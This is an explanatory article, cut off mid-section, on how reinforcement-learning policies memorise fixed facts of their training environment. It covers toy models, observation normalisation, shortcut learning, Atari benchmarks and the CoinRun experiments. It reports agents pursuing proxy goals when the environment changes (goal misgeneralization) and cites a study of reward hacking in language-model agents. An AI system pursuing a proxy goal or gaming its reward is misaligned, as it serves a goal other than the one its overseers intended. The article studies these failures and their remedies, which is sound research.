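# Policies that memorise fixed facts of their training environment instead of observing them

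## How a fixed fact of training ends up in the weights

In machine learning, a policy is a learned function that maps an agent's current observation, or its history of observations, to an action. The agent can be a video-game character, a robot arm or a drone. Its policy is usually a neural network, whose weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes the state, which is the actual condition of the environment, from the observation, which is the part of the state that the agent receives.

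Most policies come from one of two kinds of training. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, the environment returns a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that led to more reward more frequent. In imitation learning, a person or another program demonstrates the task, and the algorithm adjusts the weights until the policy's actions match the demonstration. (Supervised learning, the usual way to train an image classifier, works much the same way, with labels in place of actions.) Either way, training takes place in levels, which are concrete instances of an environment, each with its own layout and positions.

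An environment constant is a fact that keeps one value throughout training but could differ later. For example, the goal may always be in the same spot, the walls may never move, or the robot may always weigh the same. A policy can score perfectly in training without observing such a fact. If the goal is always in the far corner, "go to the far corner" and "go to the goal" produce the same actions and earn the same reward in every episode. New levels built the same way don't distinguish the two rules, because the goal is in the far corner there too.

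A memorised constant is an environment constant whose value affects a policy's actions through the weights and not through the current input. A policy reads a variable if it changes its action appropriately when that variable changes in the observation. Memorising and reading lead to different behaviour only under distribution shift, when the situations met later differ from those met in training. Some policies then do nothing useful, while others competently pursue the wrong goal, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralization. An example comes from the game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level during training.

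### A policy with two weights

The smallest policy that shows the effect takes the goal position g, a single number, and should output g. It computes w·g + b, where w and b are its only weights. With w = 1 and b = 0 it outputs g, but with w = 0 and b = 0.5 it outputs 0.5 whatever the value of g.

If the goal is at 0.5 in every episode, both policies are perfect, and so is any other policy whose weights satisfy 0.5w + b = 0.5. These solutions form a line, and some give policies that move the wrong way when the goal moves. With w = −1 and b = 1, for example, the policy goes down to 0.1 when the goal moves up to 0.9.

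If both weights start at zero, training finds the solution w = 0.2 and b = 0.4. Gradient descent, the standard method, repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, by an amount proportional to the input that the weight multiplies. Here w multiplies 0.5 and b in effect multiplies 1, so b changes twice as much as w at every step. The weights therefore stay on the line b = 2w until they reach the line of solutions. If the goal then moves from 0.5 to 0.9, the output becomes 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.4 = 0.58, an increase of 0.08, which is a fifth of the distance the goal moved.

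If the same policy is trained with the goal always at 5, w moves five times as far as b, and training stops at w = 25/26 and b = 5/26. When the goal is then moved to 7, the policy outputs 6.92, which is nearly right. In general w is g²/(g² + 1), where g is the goal's value in training, so how much the policy memorises depends on the units. With a training goal at half a metre, the policy mostly memorises the goal if the distance is written as 0.5, but if it is written as 50 centimetres, w is 2500/2501 and the policy tracks a moved goal almost perfectly.

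A policy can read a variable to a greater or lesser degree. We measure this by the policy's sensitivity to the variable, which is how much the action changes per unit change in the variable when everything else is held fixed. In this policy, the sensitivity to the goal is w, and the task requires w = 1. Training on a single goal determines what the policy does at that goal but does not determine w.

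The final weights also depend on the initial ones. *Direction Matters* (2020) restates the well-known result that, in linear regression, gradient descent ends at the perfect fit closest to where it began, because it can never move the weights in a direction that the training inputs do not span. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) shows that any solution can be reached by choosing a suitable start. With the goal at 0.5, a policy that starts at w₀ and b₀ finishes at w = 0.8w₀ − 0.4b₀ + 0.2, so it keeps four fifths of its initial weight. With the goal at 5, it keeps only a twenty-sixth. Real networks start from random weights, so two runs that differ only in their random seed can reach identical scores with quite different sensitivities.

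Deep networks are not linear, so these particular numbers do not apply to them, but training still leaves the slope undetermined. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, studied almost the same set-up, in which facts such as the goal, the mass and gravity were part of the network's input but each stayed at one value during training. They call generalising from a few such values impossible without extra structure or prior knowledge. To supply that structure, they use known equations to calculate, for each recorded step, how the reward and the next state would have changed if the fact had been slightly different, and they train on those altered records too. In a simplified supervised setting, they show that this roughly amounts to penalising the gap between the network's slope and the true slope. For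 the two-weight policy, that would add a second equation, w = 1, and leave w = 1, b = 0 as the only solution.

Each method produced ten policies. In one task, a simulated cheetah had to run at a requested speed, which was always 2 in training. Ordinary training produced policies that got worse as the requested speed fell below 2, while policies trained with the fix stayed nearly as good as before. But the ordinary policies did best at requested speeds above 2.6, with a heavier pendulum, and under changed gravity in a cart-balancing task. The fix's apparent advantage in the toy task SimpleDirection means little. The reward there is the next state multiplied by the fixed fact, which was zero in training, so ordinary training had no reward to learn from.

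### What normalisation does to a constant

Choosing units that give larger numbers doesn't solve the problem when observations are normalised, as they commonly are. Observation normalisation keeps a running mean and spread for each input, subtracts the mean and divides by the spread, so that all inputs arrive on a similar scale. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* ranks it among the most impactful implementation details, and *SimBa* (2024), which presents a network design for reinforcement learning, credits it as a key factor in its results.

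If a goal is always at 0.5, its mean is 0.5, and subtracting the mean makes the input 0. Because the weight w multiplies 0, it gets no gradient and keeps its initial value. Only b learns, and it ends at 0.5. A goal always at 5, or at 50 centimetres, also becomes 0. If w started at zero, the policy has memorised the goal completely.

An input can also be zero without normalisation. Chapman and colleagues trained policies on a pendulum task in which the goal torque, one of the inputs, was exactly 0. By the same arithmetic, ordinary training could not have changed the first-layer weights on that input. When the torque changed, these policies consistently did worse than those trained with the fix.

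If w started at a random value, moving the goal can sharply change the policy's output. The formula in *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.vec_env.vec_normalize*, from the standard reinforcement learning library Stable-Baselines3, adds 0.00000001 to the variance, divides by the square root of the sum, and clips the result to between −10 and 10. For a constant the variance is practically zero, so the divisor is about 0.0001. A goal at 0.9 becomes 4,000 and, after clipping, 10. Any shift larger than 0.001 hits the limit, so the network receives the same input for goals at 0.6 and 0.9. The policy outputs 1.0 for both if w is 0.05, and 0 if w is −0.05. Close to the training value, its sensitivity to the goal is about 500 in the first case and −500 in the second, but the policy has not learned to use the goal's position, because the random start determines the direction of its response.

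This assumes that the engineers freeze the statistics after training. Stable-Baselines3 has a setting for this, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends doing so. If the statistics keep updating, the mean gradually moves towards the new position, and the number the policy receives for the same goal changes over time.

Other software handles the near-zero spread differently. Gymnasium, the usual toolkit for building environments, starts its variance at 1 but gives that value only the weight of a ten-thousandth of an observation, so it has almost no effect after a long run. Its default safety term is 0.00000001, and it does not clip the result. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), a comparison of design choices for one family of imitation methods, keeps the divisor at 0.001 or above. OpenTau, a 2026 library for robot policies that take camera images and written instructions,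 replaces a zero spread with 1.

| Normaliser | Divisor for a constant input | What the network receives when the goal moves from 0.5 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable-Baselines3 | about 0.0001 | 10 (clipped from 4,000) |
| Gymnasium | about 0.0001 | about 4,000 |
| *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* | 0.001 | 400 |
| OpenTau | about 1 | about 0.4 |

The last of these prevents the explosion, but w still never received a gradient. OpenTau also logs a warning when a supposedly constant input changes, and the message attributes this to stale statistics or a value that an earlier step set to zero. Those are likely causes in a data pipeline, but a robot in a changed room would trigger the same warning.

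Adam Stelmaszczyk's team ran into this problem while training a simulated skeleton to run, and described it in *Learning to Run challenge solutions* (2018). One input was the strength of the psoas, a hip muscle, which was supposed to be constant. The team's normalisation filter left inputs with zero spread unscaled, so large constants drowned out smaller inputs that may have mattered more. A simulator bug also made the first strength value differ from all the later ones, which gave the filter an arbitrary mean and spread. The team abandoned automatic normalisation and scaled every input by hand.

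### Whether the policy could have looked

The two-weight policy could have read the goal from its input, but a policy's input doesn't always include the fixed fact. Researchers describe such cases with the contextual Markov decision process, a model of decision-making in which each episode has a context. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the context as something drawn at the start of an episode that stays the same until the episode ends, which makes it a formal counterpart of a level. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) allows the context to set the starting state, the dynamics and the reward, and to be hidden or observed. In these terms, an environment constant is a part of the context that takes a single value in training.

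Sometimes the fact is visible in the current observation, as when the coin is on the screen or the goal's coordinates are in the input. The policy could then learn to use the observation instead of memorising the fact, and a test can expose memorisation by changing what the policy sees. Even when the fact varies, showing it to the policy does not always help. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites earlier experiments by Benjamins and colleagues in which giving an agent direct access to the context was not always better than training it across many contexts without that access.

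Other facts can only be inferred from past observations. A single camera frame doesn't show how heavy a robot is, but the robot's response to a push does. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) deals with such hidden facts, including gravity and friction, which vary between episodes and must be inferred from the agent's own interactions. To infer them, a policy needs memory or past observations in its input. Training must also reward the inference. If the robot weighed 1 kilogram throughout training, a policy that estimates the mass gets no more reward than one that has the right force for 1 kilogram in its weights. In a 2-kilogram body, the second policy would apply the same force and get half the acceleration.

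Some facts have no effect on any observation, present or past. Removing g from the two-weight policy's input leaves only b, so the goal's position can be stored only in the weights, and storing it there is the right solution for the training task. A better algorithm would not help, because the policy cannot sense the goal. Varying the goal in training, a method called domain randomization, would only push b to the average position. The method can also reduce performance on the original task, as drone racing illustrates. The policy instead needs a sensor that detects the goal's position. Whether a fact can be inferred from observations also depends on the policy, since a policy with memory can infer a robot's mass but one without memory cannot.

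### Shortcut learning and underspecification

Much of this behaviour fits the more general idea of shortcut learning, a term that *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) applies to a range of known failures. The paper defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing when the shapes changed places, because it had learned location. Shape would have worked just as well in training, and so would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. They add that a convolutional network could not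 have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same filters everywhere in an image.

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a reinforcement learning agent trained on 47 levels of the game Sonic the Hedgehog. Maps of which pixels mattered to its actions highlighted the scoreboard and timer, which track progress because the game is deterministic. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the same training reward, so anything its policy exploited about the ground ahead did not come from seeing it.

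In these examples the network reads the wrong variable, whereas memorising a constant requires no substitute variable. The bias b acts as the weight on an input that always equals 1. That input can stand in for anything that never changes, so it is about the simplest shortcut available. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) assumes that separate sets of neurons handle the intended feature and the shortcut. This greatly simplifies a real network, but w and b are in fact separate in this way.

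In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) study why a network relies on one feature more than another. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. Its eigenfunctions are patterns of output, each with an eigenvalue for its strength. In linear networks trained on data where some clusters have far more samples than others, they found that the shortcuts were the patterns with larger eigenvalues and that these kept a large influence even after training. Their experiments extended the finding to a two-layer network and to ResNet-18, an image classifier. The two-weight policy also has an imbalance, but from scale instead of sample counts. Its kernel at the training goal is g² + 1, where w contributes g² and b contributes 1. At g = 0.5, w contributes 0.25 of the total 1.25, a share of 0.2,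 which matches the sensitivity given earlier.

The second idea is underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. The early data determine only that difference, much as the fixed goal determines only 0.5w + b. Models with the same difference but different β and D fit the early data identically but predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. Which model the fitting produces depends on the initial value of D.

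D'Amour and colleagues distinguish cases where the training data fit several rules equally well from cases where the data favour the wrong rule. In an example of the second kind, a skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, so ignoring it would have lowered accuracy in training. A goal that never moves creates no such conflict, because a policy that observes the goal's position scores exactly as well as one that has memorised it. Training a policy to observe the goal therefore need not lower its training score. The training data lack episodes with the goal somewhere else, and D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of gap a lack of positivity, a term from causal inference for combinations that never occur in the data.

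The problem also occurs outside toy equations. One study built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genetic data, each using different but nearly interchangeable genetic markers. All did about equally well on British test subjects. Their accuracy varied far more on people from other backgrounds, and the rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) includes the variation between random seeds in the statistics for medical imaging comparisons, which raises the evidence needed to claim that one model beats another. However, comparing seeds can fail to reveal the problem. A two-weight policy that starts from zero ends at w = 0.2 every time, so a hundred runs would agree perfectly and all miss the moved goal.

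## Atari games and gridworlds trained on one unchanging level

In the two-weight policy, only the goal stayed fixed, but some early reinforcement learning benchmarks kept the whole game fixed, including the layout, the starting position and the enemies' movements. The best known is the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets programs play dozens of Atari 2600 games. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) explain in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* that the Atari 2600 had no source of randomness. The software started each game in the same state, and in almost all games the same sequence of joystick moves always led to the same result.

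A program can therefore score well without looking at the screen by repeating a list of moves that worked before. This is an open-loop policy, whereas a closed-loop policy chooses each move in response to what it observes. Finding such a list can be easy. *Frog Soup* (2025) describes a simple search in Frogger that copied the game at every frame and tried each of the five possible moves. The results suggested that a naive policy could score between 32 and 36 with the usual four lives.

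### The Brute

Machado and colleagues demonstrated the problem with an algorithm called the Brute, which builds a tree of everything it has tried. The root is the start of the game, each branch is a move, and each node represents the full history of moves and screens that led to it. After each episode, the Brute adds the new nodes and rewards to the tree. Because the game is deterministic, the Brute needs to try a move only once at a given node to determine the result.

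After the episode, the Brute updates the value of each move it made, working backwards from the last node to the root. A move's value is the reward it brought plus the value of the best known move at the next node, with later rewards counting slightly less. Untried moves have a value of minus infinity, so each move's value is a lower bound on what the player could achieve from there.

In the next episode, the Brute follows the best route found so far and occasionally makes a random move. The probability of a random move at a node is 0.05/log(n + 1), where n is the number of earlier visits to that node. This is about 7% after one visit and 0.7% after a thousand, so the Brute soon rarely makes random moves early in the episode and searches further along its best route. It never compares screens, and nothing it learns at one node helps at a similar-looking one.

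Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with two methods that learn from the screen: DQN, a neural network, and Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST, a linear method that uses hand-designed image features. After 50 million frames, the Brute had the highest score in two of five games, Asterix and Space Invaders. It did worse in the other three, and in Freeway it scored 1.1 while both learners scored about 32. In an earlier comparison by Bellemare and colleagues, which used a different protocol, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

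### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues proposed a remedy called sticky actions. At every time step, with a probability of 0.25, the environment repeats the previous move instead of carrying out the new one. The probability that twenty new moves in a row all take effect immediately is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, so the Brute can hardly ever return to a node deep in its tree. The table gives average scores without and with sticky actions. Each method was trained and scored under the same conditions, so the Brute had the chance to adapt to them.

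| Game | The Brute | Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

Other kinds of randomness work less well than sticky actions. Waiting a random number of frames before the first move changes only the starting state, and methods like Brute still do well. Replacing some moves with random ones can hurt good players too. In Q\*bert, a single wrong jump can send the character off the pyramid, but with sticky actions the player can usually cancel a dangerous move in time.

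Machado and colleagues also repeat an experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, using a different type of agent. Agents that had memorised the deterministic games did significantly worse under mild randomness. Agents trained with some randomness were more robust but scored lower in the deterministic games, so the original benchmark rewarded memorising.

### A timer on the screen

DQN's input is only the last four frames, so it cannot count its moves as the Brute does. A network like this can reproduce a fixed sequence only if something on the screen shows how far the sequence has got. The scoreboard and timer could do this in the Sonic experiment described earlier.

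*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* also reports an experiment in which a black rectangle covered the scoreboard during training. On 11 unseen levels, the average reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. The agents had reached a reward of 5,000 in training, so the timer accounts for only a small part of the gap between training and unseen levels. The clouds and background textures also moved as Sonic advanced, and the maps of important pixels highlighted them too.

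The blackout is better evidence than the saliency maps. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) describes an Atari experiment in which different changes to the displayed score harmed an agent's play to different degrees, although the saliency maps looked similar each time.

Networks that predict rewards can also use the score display. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), removing the score from the screen made the predictions of a network trained on Seaquest much noisier, but a network trained on Breakout still predicted rewards correctly.

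### How many levels it takes

Sticky actions expose a policy that ignores the screen, but a policy can look at the screen and still depend on memory. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 small mazes containing objects to collect and objects to avoid. In the simplest type of maze, the best agents reached the maximum reward of 2.1 in training, however many mazes they trained on. On new mazes, agents with convolutional networks averaged −0.1 after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000.

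Zhang and colleagues measured how much the agents could memorise by randomly making each object's reward positive or negative, and keeping that sign the same whenever the maze came up again. Nothing in a new maze showed which objects had positive rewards. Agents trained on 1,000 such mazes still earned 2.0 in training, but about −0.1 on new mazes. They must have used the screen to recognise each training maze and relied on their weights to know which objects to collect.

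Sticky actions did not reveal this memorisation. Agents trained on 10 mazes and agents trained on 10,000 scored almost equally well on their training mazes with sticky actions, even though their scores on new mazes differed greatly. A repeated move shifts the agent slightly off its route, but the agent is still in a maze it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend testing on levels not used in training, even when the environment is random.

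In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues measured how many training levels an agent needs to generalise in CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates each level from a random seed. They trained Nature-CNN, the type of network used in DQN, and a deeper network called IMPALA-CNN. Each agent trained for 256 million steps, and they repeated the experiment five times. The table shows the percentage of levels solved.

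| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, new levels | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 levels, both networks had a gap of about 33 percentage points between their training and test scores. At 4,000 levels, the deeper network had almost closed the gap, while Nature-CNN still had one of 12 points. Nature-CNN's training score also fell as the number of levels grew. It could memorise 100 levels almost perfectly but never learned to play CoinRun in general that well.

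The number of training levels needed to close the gap between training and test scores depends on the game. In randomly generated mazes where the agent saw only its surroundings, the gap was 24 points with 1,000 levels and 12 points with 16,000, and it fell below one point only at 64,000. All the CoinRun test levels still had the coin at the far end, so the scores don't show whether the agents were looking for it.

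Randomness during training helps somewhat. Cobbe and colleagues replaced some of the agent's moves with random ones, which improved results on new CoinRun levels more than standard methods against overfitting did, such as penalising large weights. Zhang and colleagues found that random starting positions helped a little in their mazes, but the agents could still memorise random rewards almost perfectly.

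### The lava test

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested whether an agent memorises a single layout. The agent had to reach a goal on a small grid without stepping into lava. The layout stayed the same throughout training, but at test time the researchers moved the bridge across the lava up or down by one cell. The agent earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 point for each step, and an episode lasted at most 100 steps.

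They trained two algorithms, Rainbow (an extension of DQN) and A2C, 20 times each for a million steps per run, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. On the changed layout, Rainbow averaged −72.5 points and A2C −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others lost 100 points by bumping into the same wall for the whole episode.

The agents received a number for every cell, so their input included the lava's new position. However, the network had separate weights for each cell, and the lava cells never changed in training, so the weights for those cells acted much like the bias b in the two-weight policy. This probably explains why the agents behaved erratically when the lava moved.

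An agent could also pass this test from memory. Leike and colleagues point out that an open-loop policy could withstand small shifts by following the route that stays as far as possible from the lava in the training layout. The average score also fails to distinguish agents that hit the lava from agents that run out of time. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), a later study with lava grids, counts these outcomes separately and treats only hitting the lava as a catastrophe.

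A low score doesn't prove memorisation either. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave a text version of the test to four language models from 2025. The models weren't told the objective and hadn't been trained on the test, so they had no training route to repeat. GPT-5-mini still averaged −34.1 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking −6.5, out of a maximum of about 40. In one episode, GPT-5-mini recognised the lava but misjudged its own position, thinking it was in line with the gap, and moved up while still beneath a lava cell.

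Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller language models on the task with reinforcement learning. Validation scores rose along with training scores in models from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Unlike the 2017 networks, these models had been pretrained on text, which may have helped them read the map.

### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

The deterministic Atari problem is now widely known, but researchers still use different protocols. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends sticky actions to guard against open-loop solutions, particularly when combined with random waiting at the start. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) uses sticky actions in all 57 of its games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) turns them off for its main tests so that random moves don't obscure the effect of changes to the game itself, but it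 also reports results with them on.

New environments need their own check for determinism. For *DSLE* (2026), which lets agents fight bosses in Dark Souls, researchers replayed the same moves ten times from the same saved game. The fights first diverged at step 12 and ended after 134 to 200 steps, so an agent could memorise the boss's entrance but not the whole fight.

Separate training and test levels are now standard in Procgen, a set of games with generated levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced Procgen, includes an experiment that imitates Atari by always presenting the levels in the same order. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but a random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*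 (2026) describes the usual protocol as training on 200 levels and testing on an unlimited supply of others. In the CoinRun experiment, 200 training levels would have left a large gap between training and test performance, so the protocol is still a demanding test of generalisation.

Other tests change the game itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) takes agents trained on the original Atari games and tests them, without further training, on versions that are simpler or differ only in details such as colour. Human players tried some of the same changes, and the paper concludes that the agents are far from human intelligence. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes one part of a gridworld task at a time, such as the starting position or whether the obstacles move,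 so it is easier to tell which constant a policy depended on.

### Why these agents usually fail completely

An agent trained on one unchanging level usually has a capability failure when the level changes, because it never needed a general skill such as avoiding lava. It only had to learn the right move at each point on a familiar route. One unexpected step can take it somewhere it never visited in training, and a wrong move there can take it further from the route. The agents trained on 10 mazes scored below zero on new ones, as an untrained agent would.

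Memorisation does no harm while the level stays the same. Zhang and colleagues compare it to human muscle memory, which saves effort but can fail after a small change. They mention a bicycle with reversed steering, which can take an experienced cyclist months to learn to ride. Unlike the cyclist, who notices the problem and starts relearning, a policy with frozen weights keeps making the same mistakes.

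More varied training gives the agent some useful skills. Even CoinRun agents trained on 100 levels solved two thirds of new levels. An agent needs such skills to pursue the wrong goal competently, and it can learn them when the obstacles vary but the goal stays in the same place, as in CoinRun.

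## CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level

In CoinRun, the platforms, enemies and lava change from level to level, but the agent always starts at the left end and the coin is always at the right end, beside a wall. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) tested whether agents trained on such levels learn to look for the coin.

The agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin, which ended the episode, and nothing for anything else, so the reward matched the intended task exactly. They trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. Their network was based on the deeper of the two that Cobbe and colleagues had compared. It chose each move from a single image of the screen and had no memory of earlier images. The researchers then tested the agents, without further training, on levels where the coin was at a random reachable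 spot.

The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but they generally went past the coin to the end of the level. They picked it up mostly when it was in their way. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), an early account of the project, reports that a CoinRun model that other researchers had trained and published behaved the same way in the changed levels.

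Going right was correct in every training level, so the policy could store the direction in its weights and use the screen only for the obstacles. The bias b served the same purpose in the two-weight policy. jbkjr and Langosco suspect that training favours the rule "move as far right as possible" because it is so simple in terms of actions.

### The invisible coin

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it often, because it has to cross the level anyway. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would pick up a coin it could not see. Even agents trained with the coin always at the end reached the end without the coin somewhat less often than this baseline predicts, so they apparently took some account of the coin.

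Retellings tend to leave out that the agent may have been slightly sensitive to the coin's position. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), for example, describes an agent that ignores the coin and goes to the end of the level, which is roughly right.

Langosco and colleagues counted the episodes in which an agent missed the coin and reached the end of the level. An agent that died or got stuck more often would also have a lower count, so the difference may not mean that an agent collected more coins.

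Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained their own agent in the same way, and it collected 59.13% of the coins on 50,000 test levels. For comparison, they ran a deliberately simple policy that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down. This policy used no input from the screen and collected 55.50%.

With so many levels, chance can't explain a gap of 3.63 percentage points. But Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent may plausibly have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. An agent that survives longer passes more coins. In one level, they saw the agent jump up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

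The invisible coin is a fairer comparison than the random policy, because it removes only the sight of the coin, while the random policy also lacks the agent's skill. But deaths and stuck agents could also explain part of that difference, so it remains unclear whether the agents responded to the coin at all, and any effect it had was small.

### How many random coins it takes

Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels, about 2,000 out of 100,000, greatly improved the agents' behaviour in the test. A commenter on the 2021 post, adamShimi, read the chart as a drop in failures to about a third. Placing the coin randomly in more levels helped further.

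It is surprising that so few levels with a random coin were enough, because the agents had little to gain from looking for it. An agent that always runs right loses at most 10 points on such a level, so if 2% of levels have a random coin, it loses at most 0.2 points per level on average. It also collects many of those coins by accident. If it gets 59% of them, as Armstrong's agent did, the average loss is only about 0.08 points. An agent that looks for the coin loses nothing on the other 98% of levels, so training never penalises it for doing so.

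In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) turned this kind of calculation into a theorem. They define a proxy goal as one that calls for the same behaviour as the intended goal in training, but not elsewhere. Suppose that returns run from 0 to 1, that a share α of the training levels distinguishes the two goals, and that training stops once a policy is within ε of the best possible average return. If α is no larger than ε, a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere can be good enough for training to stop. The theorem shows only that training could produce such a policy. Whether it does depends on the network and the algorithm, which the theorem doesn't cover.

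Their experiments suggest that the 2% threshold from CoinRun is not general. In mazes where a piece of cheese was usually in one corner, ordinary training went wrong until about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. When the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, about 1% was enough.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tried to make training use rare levels more often, with methods that keep a collection of levels with high estimated regret and train on those more. A policy's regret on a level is the difference between the best possible return and the return it gets. An agent that always runs to the corner has high regret wherever the cheese is somewhere else, so such levels build up in the collection. In the corner mazes, these methods worked when 1% of levels were informative, and some worked with fewer.

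If no training level separates the two goals, these methods have nothing useful to select unless they can also edit levels and move the goal. Their estimates of regret can also be misleading. In a task with keys and chests, one of the more advanced methods did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best possible return from experience.

Armstrong and colleagues used test levels without any reward. Their proprietary algorithm, ACE, compared images from 50 test levels with images from training and produced two candidate rewards that fitted the training levels equally well, one for reaching the right-hand side and one for getting the coin. A person could then supply the single bit of information needed to choose the correct reward by picking between two pictures. After further training on that reward, the agent got 71.70% of the coins. An agent trained on the average of both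 rewards, with no help from a person, got 65.42%.

### The critic and the permeable wall

Langosco and colleagues wanted to know more precisely what the agents had learned instead of "go to the coin". They had trained the agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which uses a network with two outputs. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses this estimate to judge the actor's moves, but the critic never chooses a move itself, so the two can learn different things.

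The researchers first looked at the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no significant difference at any stage, even at the end, where it had always been in training. The critic predicted the reward from the surroundings and had in effect memorised the coin's presence there as a constant.

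Maps of the pixels that most influenced the estimate fit this result, highlighting the end wall at least as much as the coin. The coin was still highlighted occasionally, so the network may still have been able to detect it. jbkjr and Langosco found something similar inside the published CoinRun model. In ordinary levels, one of the model's internal features clearly responded to coins. When the coins were placed randomly, they appeared in several features, mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground, as if the model's detection of a coin depended on its surroundings.

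In a comment on the post, Jacob Hilton pointed out a flaw in the evidence from that model. The model was trained on the original CoinRun, but the test images came from a later version without the grey squares in the top left corner, so they differed from the training images in more than the position of the coin.

The second follow-up tested the actor. In the original test, "run to the right" and "run to the tall wall at the end" led to the same behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. An agent with the goal of being at the wall should have stopped there or come back after passing through it. The agents reached the wall 114 times, and each time they went through it and kept moving right. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor continued past it.

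The actor had therefore learned to move in a particular direction, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall, even though they shared most of their network and had trained on the same levels. Someone who inspected only the critic would have concluded that the agent was heading for the wall, and so would have predicted its behaviour incorrectly.

### A definition of goal misgeneralization

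An agent gets a low reward whether it runs competently past the coin or falls into the lava. Only the first is goal misgeneralization, in which the agent keeps its skill but uses it to pursue a different goal. Langosco and colleagues illustrate the second, a capability failure, in their conference slides by changing the contrast of the game's images, which leaves the agent unable to play properly even though the coin is in its usual place.

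To formalise the distinction, they use an idea from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). We can describe a system as a device, which maps inputs directly to outputs, or as an agent, which optimises some function. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each description given the system's behaviour.

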